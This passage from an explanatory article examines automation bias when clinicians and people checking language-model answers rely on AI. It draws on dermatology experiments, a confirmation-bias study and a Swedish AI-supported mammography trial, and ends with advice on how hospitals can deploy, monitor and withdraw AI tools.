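The written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They helped most overall only because the AI was usually right. If the AI's accuracy fell to 50% at another site and people responded the same way, written explanations would lower their accuracy by about four points, compared with three for the prediction alone. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but participants would have scored 83.3% by accepting every prediction.

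Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. With its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 33% of cases, up from 11.5%, and wrong predictions had almost no effect on them. The researchers call the physicians resilient, but people who start at 11.5% have little accuracy to lose. A comparison with medical students is better evidence of resilience, because the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task. The physicians also made limited use of the AI's good advice, since they were still right far less often than it was.

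### Whether the reviewer should answer first

In both dermatology experiments, some participants gave a diagnosis and then saw the AI's answer, while others saw the AI's answer from the start and later reconsidered without it. Final accuracy was about the same either way.

The order seemed to matter more for how people responded to the AI's mistakes. The researchers called participants deferential if they were right only on cases the AI got right. Seeing the AI's answer first raised the deferential share by 19 percentage points among physicians who received written explanations. Among the public, the share rose by about eight points on average, but this was not statistically significant. Each participant saw only about two AI errors, so some will have been classed as deferential by chance. The researchers still recommend that people answer before seeing the AI's answer, and Zewe's MIT News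 article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a variant in which the AI then suggests other conditions to consider.

People who supervise language models face the same problem when they check an answer they have already read. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people to verify a model's answers to difficult two-option questions in law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the model was usually right, and it answered 75% of the questions correctly.

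In the first study, 192 people each questioned a model about four problems. Their accuracy rose from roughly 55% to 71%, which was still lower than if they had accepted every answer the model gave. The half who had first read the model's arguments for both options were more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read the model's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, depending on whether the model also gave them research suggestions. Research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, and a $15 bonus for each right answer did not prevent this. The researchers attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

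Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers and scored 73%. That group is too small for a firm comparison, but its score can illustrate the value of independent work. If a researcher who is right 73% of the time and a model that is right 75% of the time err independently on two-option questions, they will agree on about 62% of them, and their shared answer will be right 89% of the time. When they disagree, each will be right about half the time. Comparing their answers therefore identifies the 38% of questions that need another look, though it doesn't raise accuracy by itself. That information is lost if the researcher reads the model's answer first and is swayed by it.

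Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Newer models are right more often, so deferring to them is correct more often, but each remaining error is also harder to notice.

### What the Swedish mammography trial settled

Experiments like these use selected cases and readers who know they are being tested. A randomised trial can measure what happens to patients when a hospital uses the full combination of readers and AI, including the readers' bad habits. According to the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, US hospitals widely adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided detection, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane argues that the clinician and the model should be evaluated together.

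Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report such a trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them look for cancers.

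| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. They are the trial's closest measure of missed cancers that mattered. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result narrowly meets that standard.

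The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, and that about 82 interval cancers (those that appear between screenings) occurred with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI therefore found roughly 75 more cancers but prevented at most about 11 interval cancers. The next screening would probably have found some of the others, and some might never have caused harm. The improvement was in invasive cancers, so the additional cancers are less likely to be mostly harmless, but the trial's figures do not show how many women will live longer.

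We can learn a lot from the trial without knowing why the AI gave its scores. Randomisation made the two groups of women alike, so any shortcut that seriously harmed the AI's performance in these clinics would have worsened the AI arm's results, as would automation bias. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) also reports an interim finding that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. For Swedish clinics like those in the trial, the trial's results are much stronger evidence than heat maps that look sensible.

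Clinics elsewhere may have different scanners and patients, and countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram start from a different standard. The AI software also changes over time. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the system as Transpara version 1.7.0. Enrollment ended in December 2022 and these results were published in January 2026, so a hospital that buys the product now may receive a version that the trial didn't test.

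Even at the original sites, the average could hide a rare failure. The AI arm had about 420 cancers. If the system made radiologists miss every case of a type that accounts for 1% of cancers, about four women would be affected, and sensitivity would fall by only one percentage point.

### Choosing how to use the system

Where independence matters most, a hospital can hide the AI's answer until the radiologist has recorded one. This takes longer, and the evidence for it comes from experiments rather than trials. The radiologists in the Swedish trial worked with the AI's support, and the trial did not test whether reading first would have been better. But recording both answers also lets the hospital calculate its own kappa once it knows the outcomes, and check whether its radiologists and AI err on different cases.

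Other remedies for automation bias take less work. According to the radiology society RSNA, Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each answer, teaching them how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Accountability alone may not be enough, since paying the freelancers for right answers did not stop them from becoming more confident in wrong ones.

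Some hospitals may do better to divide cases between people and AI than to have them work on each one together. Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, recommend this, according to Radiology Business. The Swedish trial did this in part, by using the AI to select which mammograms a second radiologist would read. If the AI misses a cancer, however, the mammogram may get one reader instead of two, and that reader may search less carefully if the AI has marked nothing.

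The hospital should list the scanners, patient groups, kinds of examination and software version for which it has evidence, and set its software to withhold the AI's answer in all other cases. At hospital B, a rule that allowed only the mix of scanners tested at hospital A would have blocked the scanner-reading system before it was used on any patient.

**Referring unusual cases.** Cases worth sending to a second person include those on which the AI and the first reviewer disagree, those with images unlike the ones in the test, and those of patients from groups in which an audit found a weakness. In the dermatology experiments, the AI tended to do better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when symptoms were atypical or the photograph contained something unexpected. The second person should judge the case before seeing the AI's answer. In the example of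 1,000 cases with independent errors, referring every disagreement means 95 extra readings. It cannot catch the 2.5 cases on which the AI and the first reviewer are both wrong, a number that rises to 25 if they share half their errors.

A system can drift, becoming less accurate without any change to its software, because the patients or the equipment change. The quickest sign is often a change in the share of cases it flags. If a system normally flags 10% of scans and a hospital takes 1,000 a month, the count should be between about 80 and 120 in most months. A count of 150 warrants investigation. The scanner-reading system's failure would have been obvious at once at hospital B, where it would have flagged every patient or none.

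A steady count is less reassuring, because new misses and new false alarms can cancel out. Pesapane recommends writing a one-line note whenever the radiologist and the AI overrule each other, which after a year shows where the tool fails in that department. The hospital also needs outcomes, but interval cancers take up to two years to appear, and a random check of cleared mammograms finds few misses. If two in every 1,000 contain a missed cancer, rereading 500 will find about one. Rereading cleared scans that a radiologist found doubtful or that came from new equipment is likely to find more.

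**A hospital should decide in advance when to withdraw an AI system.** Some triggers need no statistics, such as an untested software update or a single failure of a kind the hospital has ruled unacceptable. Others need a threshold. Suppose a hospital expects five serious misses a quarter and suspends the system if there are 11 or more. Chance alone would trigger a suspension about once in 73 quarters. But if the true rate doubled to ten, the count would still have a 58% chance of staying below the threshold in any one quarter. The hospital could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, or add up the misses over a longer period and accept a slower response.

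Stopping also requires enough people to do the work without the AI. A clinic that has used the 44% saving to reduce its staff cannot immediately return to two radiologists per mammogram, so it needs to arrange for extra readers before it switches the system on.
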